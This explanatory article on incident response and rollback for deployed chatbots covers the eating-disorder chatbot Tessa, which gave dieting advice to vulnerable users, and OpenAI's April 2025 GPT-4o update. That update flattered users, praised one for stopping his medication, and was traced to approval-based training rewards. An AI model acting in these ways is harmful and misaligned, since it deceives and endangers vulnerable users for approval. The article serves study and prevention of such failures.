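# Incident Response and Rollback for Chatbots in Health, Mental Health and Customer Service

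## How a chatbot in service is changed, watched and withdrawn

Health services, charities, airlines and city governments now use chatbots to handle questions that staff used to answer, and some have given advice that hurt people or cost them money. An incident is any event in which a deployed chatbot causes harm or gives answers that could plausibly cause it. Incident response means noticing that a chatbot is giving harmful or wrong answers, stopping those answers and restoring a safe service. One of its tools is rollback, a return to an earlier version of the model, the instructions or the software.

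Up to three organisations can be responsible for a chatbot. The operator offers it to the public under its own name, the vendor builds or runs it for the operator, and the model provider trains and serves the underlying language model. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. When the roles are split, the organisation that users complain to often cannot fix the faulty part and may not know that another company has changed it.

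### The layers, and who can change them

A user types a question into the interface, which includes the chat window, the buttons and any notices or age checks. A filter may check the message for topics that need a refusal or a human being. Simple chatbots then pick a scripted reply, which a person wrote in advance, and many newer ones keep scripts for emergencies. Otherwise the software sends the system prompt, the conversation so far and often some retrieved documents, such as passages from a refund policy or a medical leaflet, to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate answers. The system prompt contains standing instructions that come before the user's words, and staff can change it without retraining the model. The model writes an answer, and a second filter may check it before the user sees it.

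A wrong dose in an answer could therefore come from an outdated leaflet, a careless system prompt or the model's own invention, and each needs a different repair by a different company. Contracts vary, but control usually divides roughly like this:

| Layer | Operator | Vendor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Controls its own site | Often supplies the chat window | Only if it is also the operator |
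| Scripted replies | Approves the wording | Edits and installs them | No control |
| System prompt | Only if the contract gives access | Writes and edits it | Can add instructions of its own |
| Retrieved documents | Owns the texts | Sets how the search picks passages | Only if it supplies the search |
| Filters | Chooses which topics to block | Builds and adjusts them | Runs its own, which others may be unable to remove |
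| Language model | At most chooses which one | Chooses and switches | Trains, updates and retires it |

The division of control between model providers and the firms that build on their models changes over time. On 24 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released healthcare configurations of its models for other firms to build on. Their web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources, so a clinic that uses one of these configurations lets OpenAI partly decide which documents its chatbot can find.

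### Changes the operator did not make

A chatbot can start behaving differently even when its operator changes no settings. The simplest cause is the model name the operator uses. Some names refer to a fixed, dated version, while others always point to the newest one. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, points to a recent model from ChatGPT. OpenAI moved it to a new version on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, or every six to nine weeks. It suggests chat-latest for trying out improvements and recommends other models for finished products.

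A fixed version gives protection only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. It advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching.

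Repairs also change a chatbot's behaviour. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at interpreting images. It recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

A chatbot's behaviour can also change when the model itself does not. The eating disorder chatbot Tessa began giving different answers after its vendor altered the software. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three separate product changes, all resolved by 20 April, and adds that the service through which other companies reach the model was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected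 a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Inconsistent complaints are easy to dismiss as noise, which makes this kind of fault hard to diagnose even for the company that caused it.

### Trying a change on a few users first

Most incidents at Google follow a new release of software or settings, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*. The usual precaution is a canary release, in which the company gives the new version to a small share of users, compares their experience with everyone else's, and widens the release only if agreed measures stay within limits. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it only 5% of traffic, instead of all of it, reduces the overall failure rate from 20% to 1% (0.20 × 0.05).

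An A/B test is set up much like a canary release, but its purpose is to learn which of two versions is better. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software site martinfowler.com, advises against using one rollout for both. A canary release should produce a result in minutes or hours, while an A/B test can take days to gather enough data.

Both methods depend on what the company measures. Before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results looked good, but the update was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that the tests lacked the right signals to show this. Approval ratings were a poor way to detect the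 fault because people often like being agreed with.

### Why harmful advice is harder to detect than an outage

When a website fails, its servers return error codes and monitoring software can raise an alarm within minutes, but a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice returns a success code. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes the same problem in ordinary software, where a request can succeed technically and still deliver the wrong content. Only an end-to-end test will detect this. For a chatbot, that test is a probe conversation, a prepared dialogue that staff run against the live service to check whether it still answers safely.

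*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between whether a service is running and whether it still works as intended. The second is harder to determine because there is often no trusted set of correct answers to compare with. Experts can label real conversations afterwards, but this is slow and expensive.

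User complaints are an obvious substitute, but not a very good one. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually does not know, so they may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and a person who has just received confident, wrong reassurance may be content. The damage then happens elsewhere, perhaps in an emergency department days later, where nobody connects it with the chat. Rao and colleagues also raise the possibility that harm could be spread across thousands of people and be invisible in any single case. One participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so the known cases probably over-represent harms that journalists can see.

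Transcript review, in which staff read a sample of real conversations, shows problems more directly, but privacy protections can restrict it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's evaluations did not capture the decline in Claude's answers that users reported in 2025, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations. Anthropic handled the fault publicly, as firms handle outages. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that mitigations were in place on 12 September and that the incident was closed on 17 September.

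### From a disclaimer to a shutdown

Once someone has noticed the fault, the operator can respond in several ways, listed here from mildest to strongest. Only the rollback time comes from a documented case (ChatGPT in April 2025). The other times are estimates based on the technical work involved, and they exclude the time an organisation needs to decide.

| Response | How fast | What it leaves unfixed |
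|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Minutes to hours | The answers themselves; many users will not read it |
| Blocked topic | Hours | The underlying fault; unusual wording can slip past the block, and harmless questions can get caught |
| Prompt change | Hours | The model's tendencies, which may return in long or unusual conversations |
| Feature switched off | Minutes if a switch exists, otherwise days | Similar faults in the rest of the service |
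| Rollback | About a day for ChatGPT; longer if nobody kept the old version ready | Any faults in the old version |
| Restriction of a user group | Hours if accounts record who belongs to it, otherwise weeks or more | The behaviour, for everyone still admitted |
| Full shutdown | Minutes | Harm already done, and the needs of people who relied on the service |

The first three are usually patches, which correct a particular behaviour while the service keeps running. Companies often combine a quick measure with a slower one. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April 2025 to reduce the flattery, then began a full rollback the next day. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. An operator that relies on another company's model may be unable to roll back, because it can return to an earlier model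 only while the provider still offers it.

Shutting down a chatbot is technically easy, so most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can restrict models after release, notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other services to depend on it. The paper raises the concern that companies will hesitate more once many products rely on a model. A helpline that no longer has its human staff could hesitate too.

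### The response cycle from computer security

Computer security has an established routine for incidents: prepare, detect, contain, recover and learn. NIST's 2012 guide drew it as a circle of four phases, one of which combined containment and recovery. The current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaces the circle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation. Detect, Respond (which includes containment) and Recover cover the incident itself. Organisations learn throughout all six, because recovery now often takes weeks or months and they should usually share a lesson as soon as they have one.

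Much of this also applies to chatbots. In the preparation stage, Nelson and colleagues want contracts with outside providers to define each party's responsibilities, including who may deactivate a service immediately. For detection, they want outsiders to have a way to report problems and staff to take those reports seriously. To keep an incident from spreading, they suggest deciding how long each containment measure should last, such as hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. Recovery includes confirming that the restored system works normally. They also warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue there unnoticed. For a chatbot vendor, those systems would include every operator's deployment of the same software.

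NIST's definition of an incident carries over less well. It covers threats to information systems and violations of law or security policy, and its examples are all attacks. It may not cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice while working as its builders intended, so a security team could follow its plan and never open a case. Even within security, response plans specific to AI are still a gap. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked developing such plans third for cost-effectiveness.

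### The dates that measure a case

Five dates let us compare an incident involving a charity's chatbot with one involving an airline's. The start of the fault is the day the harmful behaviour began. The first warning is the earliest known time that someone told the operator or vendor about it, or that their own staff noticed it. The first public report is the first news story or widely seen post. Containment is the first action that stops or sharply reduces the harmful behaviour for users. The final outcome is the end of the matter, such as a repaired service, a permanent withdrawal or a court ruling. Detection time runs from the start of the fault to the first warning, and response time runs from the first warning to containment.

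In an invented example, a vendor runs a chatbot for a pharmacy chain. On 3 March the vendor replaces the leaflets that the chatbot retrieves, and one new leaflet lacks a warning against combining two medicines. The chatbot starts telling customers that the combination is safe. On 12 March a doctor writes to the chain's general enquiries address, and nobody forwards the message. A local newspaper runs the story on 24 March. The vendor blocks the topic on 25 March and restores the old leaflets the next day. The chain reopens the topic on 30 June, after a review.

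Detection took nine days and response took thirteen. Blocking the topic counts as containment, although the rollback came a day later. If 40 customers a day asked the question, 360 got the wrong answer before anyone warned the chain and another 520 got it afterwards. Measuring the response from the newspaper story would make it look as if the chain reacted in a single day.

The date of the first warning is the least certain, because operators rarely publish the complaints they receive. If an earlier complaint came to light, detection time would shrink and response time would grow by the same amount, so the total from start to containment would still be 22 days.

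## The eating disorder chatbot Tessa, 2022 to 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website from February 2022 to 30 May 2023. It withdrew Tessa after the chatbot gave dieting advice to people who said they had eating disorders. NEDA operated the chatbot, and the vendor was X2AI, a San Francisco company now called Cass. University researchers had written the original conversations, but by the time NEDA withdrew Tessa, the software contained a part that they had not written and that NEDA says it did not know about.

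### A prevention course with prewritten replies

NEDA funded the project in 2018. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis, led a team looking for ways technology could help in a field where only about one patient in five gets formal treatment, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* The researchers had an online prevention course that worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but moderators were too expensive for a large audience. Tessa was a cheaper substitute for them. It led women aged 18 to 30 through an introduction and eight short conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments. The course, Body Positive, was for women at risk of an eating disorder, not those who already had one.

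Tessa was rule-based, meaning it followed fixed rules to choose among scripted replies. But X2AI's software also judged whether a comment was positive or negative, and the company's wider platform supplied a crisis module triggered by certain keywords. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* therefore argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based. Still, this version could choose an unsuitable sentence but could not compose a new one. In a small trial, college students who used it had larger reductions in their concerns about weight and shape than a control group, both three and six months later.

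### What sixty hours of reading found

The researchers tested Tessa with the public well before NEDA launched it. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent it 52,129 comments. From December 2019, seven team members, who were mental health professionals and supervised psychology students, read the transcripts every month. Each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month, which took at most two hours, and the reading took no more than 60 hours over six months. The team also held eight one-hour meetings to agree on fixes and spent an unreported amount of time writing new replies.

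The readers covered about 157,000 lines, including Tessa's own 105,000 messages, and spent an average of less than a second and a half on each. They had no scoring scheme and did not check whether two readers would flag the same lines. Their reading still showed that Tessa's standard praise could reward harmful answers. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user replied with a plan not to eat, and the chatbot answered, "Take a moment to pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". The team replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question. The researchers acknowledged that the new reply no longer rewarded the plan directly but did not address it either.

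The researchers could make such patches themselves, without waiting for X2AI. From 10 March 2020, after many changes, they read another 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors. But one of their own changes, a reminder added in January 2020, had stopped users from unsubscribing. They recommended regular transcript review even for a finished programme, because later changes could introduce new faults.

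### A vendor upgrade and two early warnings

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Cass ran it for free, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Later in 2022, Cass added generative AI, which composes new answers, to its chatbots, including Tessa. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, described this as a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). He has given no exact date, so the start of the fault is uncertain by several months.

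Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the company restricted the feature's data to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Restricting the sources could help with accuracy, but the main problem was that advice from a respectable source could still harm the people NEDA served. Doctors may reasonably give standard weight-loss advice to someone who needs to lose weight for health reasons, but the same advice can make an eating disorder worse.

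The earliest known warning came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating disorder charity in Massachusetts. Tessa had sent her messages telling her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and choose "healthy" snacks. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Ostroff objected that the chatbot was encouraging a dieting mentality and concluded that NEDA had either written the text itself or failed to test what it had been given.

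Rauws says a similar event followed in early 2023. This time, he says, NEDA told Cass about an answer from the new generative feature that fell outside the charity's guidelines, and Cass dealt with it right away. He declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know which event he meant.

### The human helpline closes

NEDA had also run a helpline for more than 20 years. It had five or six paid staff and 90 to 165 volunteers, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Demand had more than doubled since before the pandemic. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take six to eleven days. NEDA's managers also worried about legal liability, because more callers were in crisis and the volunteers had no crisis training.

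In March 2023 the paid staff formed a union. *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), a National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) docket, records four votes in favour and none against. On 31 March, four days after the staff notified NEDA that the result was official, the charity told them they would lose their jobs in June. KFF Health News and NPR obtained a recording of the call, in which the board's chair described "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), one of the workers accused NEDA of retaliation. NEDA denied that the decision was related to the union. On 31 May the NLRB approved requests to withdraw two charges against the charity, as *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023) and a second NLRB docket of the same name show.

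NEDA later said that its decisions about the helpline and about Tessa were separate and that people had confused them. That is hard to accept entirely, given the recorded call and an email in which NEDA told volunteers it would "pivot" to AI-assisted technology. Fitzsimmons-Craft had never intended Tessa to replace the helpline. She told NPR, in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, that Tessa was not an open-ended tool that would offer "a listening ear".

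She also said that Tessa could not "go off the rails". Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice-president for communications, told Gizmodo that it "can't go off script" (*Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*). Both assurances were true of the version the researchers had tested, but the website was no longer running that version.

### Maxwell's post and the takedown

NPR reported the helpline's closure on 24 May 2023, and the news led many people to try Tessa. One was Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. She asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and its answer mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for more detail, it gave her weight-loss advice, including calorie restriction. She described the exchange on Instagram on 29 May.

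*'This robot causes harm'* (The Daily Dot, 2023) reports that Chase called this "a flat out lie" in a comment. Maxwell sent Chase screenshots, and Chase deleted her comments. NEDA announced on Tuesday 30 May that it had taken Tessa down, less than 24 hours after it received the screenshots. *Eating disorder helpline takes down chatbot after it gave weight loss advice* (Wells, 2023) reports that Maxwell puts the interval at a few hours.

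By then, others had repeated the test. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised her against losing weight. Tessa still gave her weight-loss advice. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) also reported that Conason had recreated the fault. Her result matters because NEDA at first suspected sabotage. Thompson told VentureBeat that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). Some visitors may well have tried, but Maxwell began with an ordinary question, and Conason used the kind of remarks she hears from patients. An eating disorder charity should expect its chatbot to receive both.

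### What the parties dispute

In Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023), Thompson at first described Tessa as "a closed system" that could not find new content. When a reporter for The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) asked Rauws about this, he said some of Cass's chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa did. He confirmed only later that it did. NEDA and Cass both apologised but still disagreed about much of what had happened.

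| Question | Cass | NEDA | The researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the snack advice of October 2022? | It was prewritten text, unrelated to generative AI | Passed on the complaint; no known account of the author | Their team did not write it |
| What happened in early 2023? | NEDA reported a bad generated answer, and Cass corrected it | Thompson cannot identify the event | No known account |
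| Did NEDA agree to generated answers? | The contract covered the change | Nobody told the charity, and it would have refused | Fitzsimmons-Craft was not involved in Tessa's later development |
| What went wrong in May 2023? | The new feature departed from its guidelines in 0.1% of cases | Cass had changed Tessa without NEDA's knowledge or approval | Some function like ChatGPT's had probably been switched on |

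Cass's admission shows that Tessa had a generative feature from 2022. Fitzsimmons-Craft had already suspected something similar after reading Maxwell's conversation, she told Scripps News for *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*. The screenshots and NEDA's own statements show that Tessa gave harmful advice in May 2023. Later writers have described the chatbot in conflicting ways, each of which fits part of its history. *Private Yet Social* (2024), a paper on chatbots and eating disorder recovery, presents it as based on a large language model, while a 2025 safety proposal calls it scripted.

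It is harder to decide whether NEDA knew that Tessa could compose answers. The claims about the contract could both be true, since a contract can allow a vendor to upgrade its software without requiring it to explain each upgrade to the customer. Neither side appears to have published the contract. NEDA's public behaviour suggests that its leaders did not know. If Chase had known, she would have been taking a strange risk by promising that Tessa could not leave its script and by calling Maxwell a liar. The event of early 2023, if it happened as Rauws describes, is weak evidence that NEDA did know, because someone there could have reported a bad answer without realising that a generative model had produced it.

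No one has acknowledged writing the snack advice. It may have come from Cass's shared platform. The vendor's general chatbot, Tess, was customisable, and *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions that one US health system had adapted it to support weight management in adolescents with signs of prediabetes. The researchers' transcripts from 2019 and 2020 also show modules from the wider platform interrupting the Body Positive course, and the team disabled those it did not need. There is no direct evidence, however, that the snack advice reached Tessa this way.

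The response time depends on which warning one counts. Tessa was shut down less than a day after Maxwell's screenshots, some months after the event Cass describes, and between seven and eight months after Ostroff's complaint. It is fair to treat Ostroff's complaint as a separate incident, since a patch had removed the wording she reported. But it was also a warning that Tessa contained diet advice its designers did not recognise, and there is no sign that anyone then checked the rest of its answers.

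### How many people saw harmful advice

Nobody outside Cass and NEDA can say how widely Tessa was used, and they may not know either. NEDA first said that more than 2,500 people had used it, a figure repeated in Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for 'Harmful' Responses After Firing Human Staff* (2023). Within days, Thompson put the number at 5,289. Her count of messages over the holiday weekend also varied, from 25,000 to the 28,000 reported in The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

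Cass's figure of 0.1% represents about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000. A rate per message makes the problem look smaller than a rate per person would. In the researchers' study, each user and Tessa exchanged about 65 messages in total. At that length, 25,000 messages would represent about 380 people, and the 25 unhealthy messages could have reached up to 25 of them, or 6% to 7%. The real share may have been lower, because people who were only testing Tessa probably wrote less and some received several unhealthy messages each. It also depends on what Cass classed as unhealthy, which it has not explained.

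The count leaves out the months between the upgrade and that weekend. If Tessa's 5,289 earlier users wrote as much as those in the study, they and the chatbot exchanged about 345,000 messages, an unknown number of them after the upgrade. Thompson said that the earlier users had made no complaints to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. Having few complaints would be weak evidence that Tessa's advice was safe, because a person with an eating disorder may welcome dieting advice. Joanna Kandel, head of another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, told The New York Times that its helpline had taken calls from people who were very upset by their conversations with Tessa. She did not say how many had called or when they had used Tessa.

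### Who was reading the transcripts

No public account shows that anyone routinely read Tessa's transcripts after the study's reviews ended in May 2020. NEDA's email to volunteers called Tessa "moderated", but the charity has not explained who moderated it. Rauws said Cass could fix flaws in less than an hour when users pointed them out, so the process he described depended on complaints. The company may have made other checks that it has not mentioned. It had the messages, since it counted the harmful ones after the weekend.

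Reading the transcripts would have taken little time. The researchers spent at most 60 hours on 2,409 users, or about a minute and a half per user. At that rate, 5,289 users over 15 months would have taken about 130 hours, or nine hours a month. This assumes conversations of similar length and leaves out the meetings and repairs. A reviewer might still have missed a rare bad answer, but the researchers had shown that a small team could read everything. A charity with as many as 165 helpline volunteers at a time could probably have found nine hours a month, if it had access to the transcripts and had known that the software had changed.

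### What became of Tessa and the helpline

Thompson said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had revalidated all its content, and gave no date for its return. NEDA soon removed all mention of Tessa from its website, according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* Later papers on the case mention no relaunch.

The helpline closed as planned at the start of June, so people seeking help from NEDA lost both Tessa and the helpline within a few days and had no person at the charity to turn to instead. Thompson told WIRED, in *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), that NEDA would offer a new website and in-person events, and would direct people to Crisis Text Line, a separate charity. NEDA also kept its online screening tool and a map of treatment resources. None of these replaced the NEDA volunteers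 with personal experience of an eating disorder, whom some callers had valued most.

### A filter to prevent another Tessa

In *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) argue that a simple safety layer could have prevented the incident. Their design first checks the user's message for dieting terms and calorie figures. A language model then writes an answer, followed by a verdict on whether that answer is safe. The software withholds the answer until it has read the verdict, and blocks it if the verdict is negative, missing or unreadable. One call to the model produces both the answer and the verdict, which costs less than using a second model to judge the answer.

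They tested the parts of this design separately and in combination on 100 artificial prompts, which another language model had written. Half sought unsafe diet advice and half were harmless. These are the results for the unsafe half, with processing time and text volume relative to a model that had no safety instructions:

| Method | Unsafe prompts blocked, of 50 | Time | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
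| No safety instructions | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter | 26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Separate judge of the answer | 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in one call | 50 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The weak result for the strict system prompt is useful because operators often try to fix a chatbot by changing its prompt first. However, the model tested was small, with about two billion parameters, and a stronger one might follow its instructions better. The perfect scores are less informative than they look because Reddy and Reddy do not report how many of the 50 harmless prompts each method blocked, and a filter that refused every message would also score 50 out of 50. Even on prompts like these, 50 successes in a row are statistically consistent with a true miss rate of about 6%. For a judge that screened only the users' questions, the paper reports 47 blocked prompts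 in the text but 50 in the table.

The same small model wrote and judged the answers, so it could miss the same problem twice, as the paper acknowledges. The prototype also does not hand users in crisis over to a human or track risky remarks from earlier in a conversation. The snack advice Ostroff received would be a harder test than most of the artificial prompts because it contained no calorie figures or mention of losing weight.

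Reddy and Reddy treat Tessa as a scripted chatbot, but they also blame weak control over vendor changes, and the case supports them on that second point. Cass could have put a filter of this kind between its new feature and Tessa's users in 2022. NEDA had no reason to ask for one while it believed that every answer came from a fixed script. NEDA would first have needed a contract that required Cass to announce such a change.

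## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and its rollback

NEDA says it did not know what its vendor had done to Tessa. OpenAI was in a much stronger position because it both operates ChatGPT and provides the model. Yet in April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. No other rollback of a language model has such a full public record. OpenAI published a long account on 2 May 2025. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added a view from inside the company, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

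One user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. But when another user said he would stop taking his medication, ChatGPT told him it was proud of him, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

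### From Thursday's rollout to Tuesday's rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reproduces the release note, which mentioned only "subtle changes" to how the model responded. OpenAI later admitted that it had told users too little about the update because it hadn't expected them to notice much difference.

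Complaints started right away. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), by Saturday Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and had promised a fix. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that he recognized the problem on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to withdraw the update.

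Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison (2025), a software developer, published the wording before and after. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the whole problem. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause, and other observers noted that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

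The new prompt could reduce the flattery but not remove it, because training had built the behaviour into the model, as former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out.

The rollback began on Monday 28 April, while ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find the cause. Free users had the earlier version back overnight, and paying users got it later on Tuesday. Counting from the start of the update's rollout, containment through the new prompt took between three and four days, and the full rollback took about five.

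### How several improvements added up to flattery

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o in two main steps. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many prompts, and software scores each answer using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct and safe and whether users would like it. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's resulting behavior depends on how much each signal counts towards the total score.

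The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. Then two separate changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to the ratings.

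| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would see the honest answer score well above the flattering one, but with both changes, training starts to reward flattery. The real interaction was probably more complicated, since fresher data and memory may not act through the weights at all. OpenAI has found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some conversations but has no evidence that it does so generally. It called its whole explanation an early assessment and has not published the weights.

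The thumbs ratings may also get too much of the blame. OpenAI had already shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences, according to people involved in the training who were cited in a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. If so, users' approval was shaping the model well before April, and the new reward strengthened an existing tendency. Removing that reward would therefore not be enough to make GPT-4o candid.

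### Why the checks before launch did not stop it

Engineers had made many candidate versions, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. The version that did best with users came to be called HH inside the company. It went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
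| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Passed |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing | Long hands-on conversations with staff who know the intended behaviour | HH felt "off", but OpenAI launched it |

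The update passed its offline evaluations because none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a concern. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

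The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mainly on misuse, such as requests for help with a crime. A user who asks for an opinion on a business plan means no harm, but the model's answer can still do harm. OpenAI did test high-stakes questions about health, but it has not said whether those tests included users who announced a bad decision and hoped for praise. It used its tests for false statements and deception mostly to track progress over time, and the results did not usually block a release.

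The A/B test lacked a useful measure, but its deeper flaw was that OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as part of the training reward and as one way to judge the result. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on a test of approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better in any other way. The other measures also favored flattery. The rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and a flattering chatbot may well bring people back.

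Test users liked HH, but the public complained within hours. One likely reason is that people tire of praise. A rating captures the reaction to a single answer, and OpenAI concluded that it had paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether most people disliked HH. Some probably enjoyed it, but that would not have made it safe, since the man who wanted to stop his medication might have enjoyed his answer too.

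The expert testers, from the Model Behavior team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, came closest to finding the fault. One member told The New York Times that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users excessively. Accounts differ on how clearly the team raised the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

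Both accounts could be true if the formal test results mentioned only tone while colleagues used the word "sycophancy" among themselves. The difference affects how much blame OpenAI's managers deserve, because overruling a vague unease is easier to excuse than overruling a warning about a specific fault. However, OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so even a vague complaint about tone should have prompted someone to check for it.

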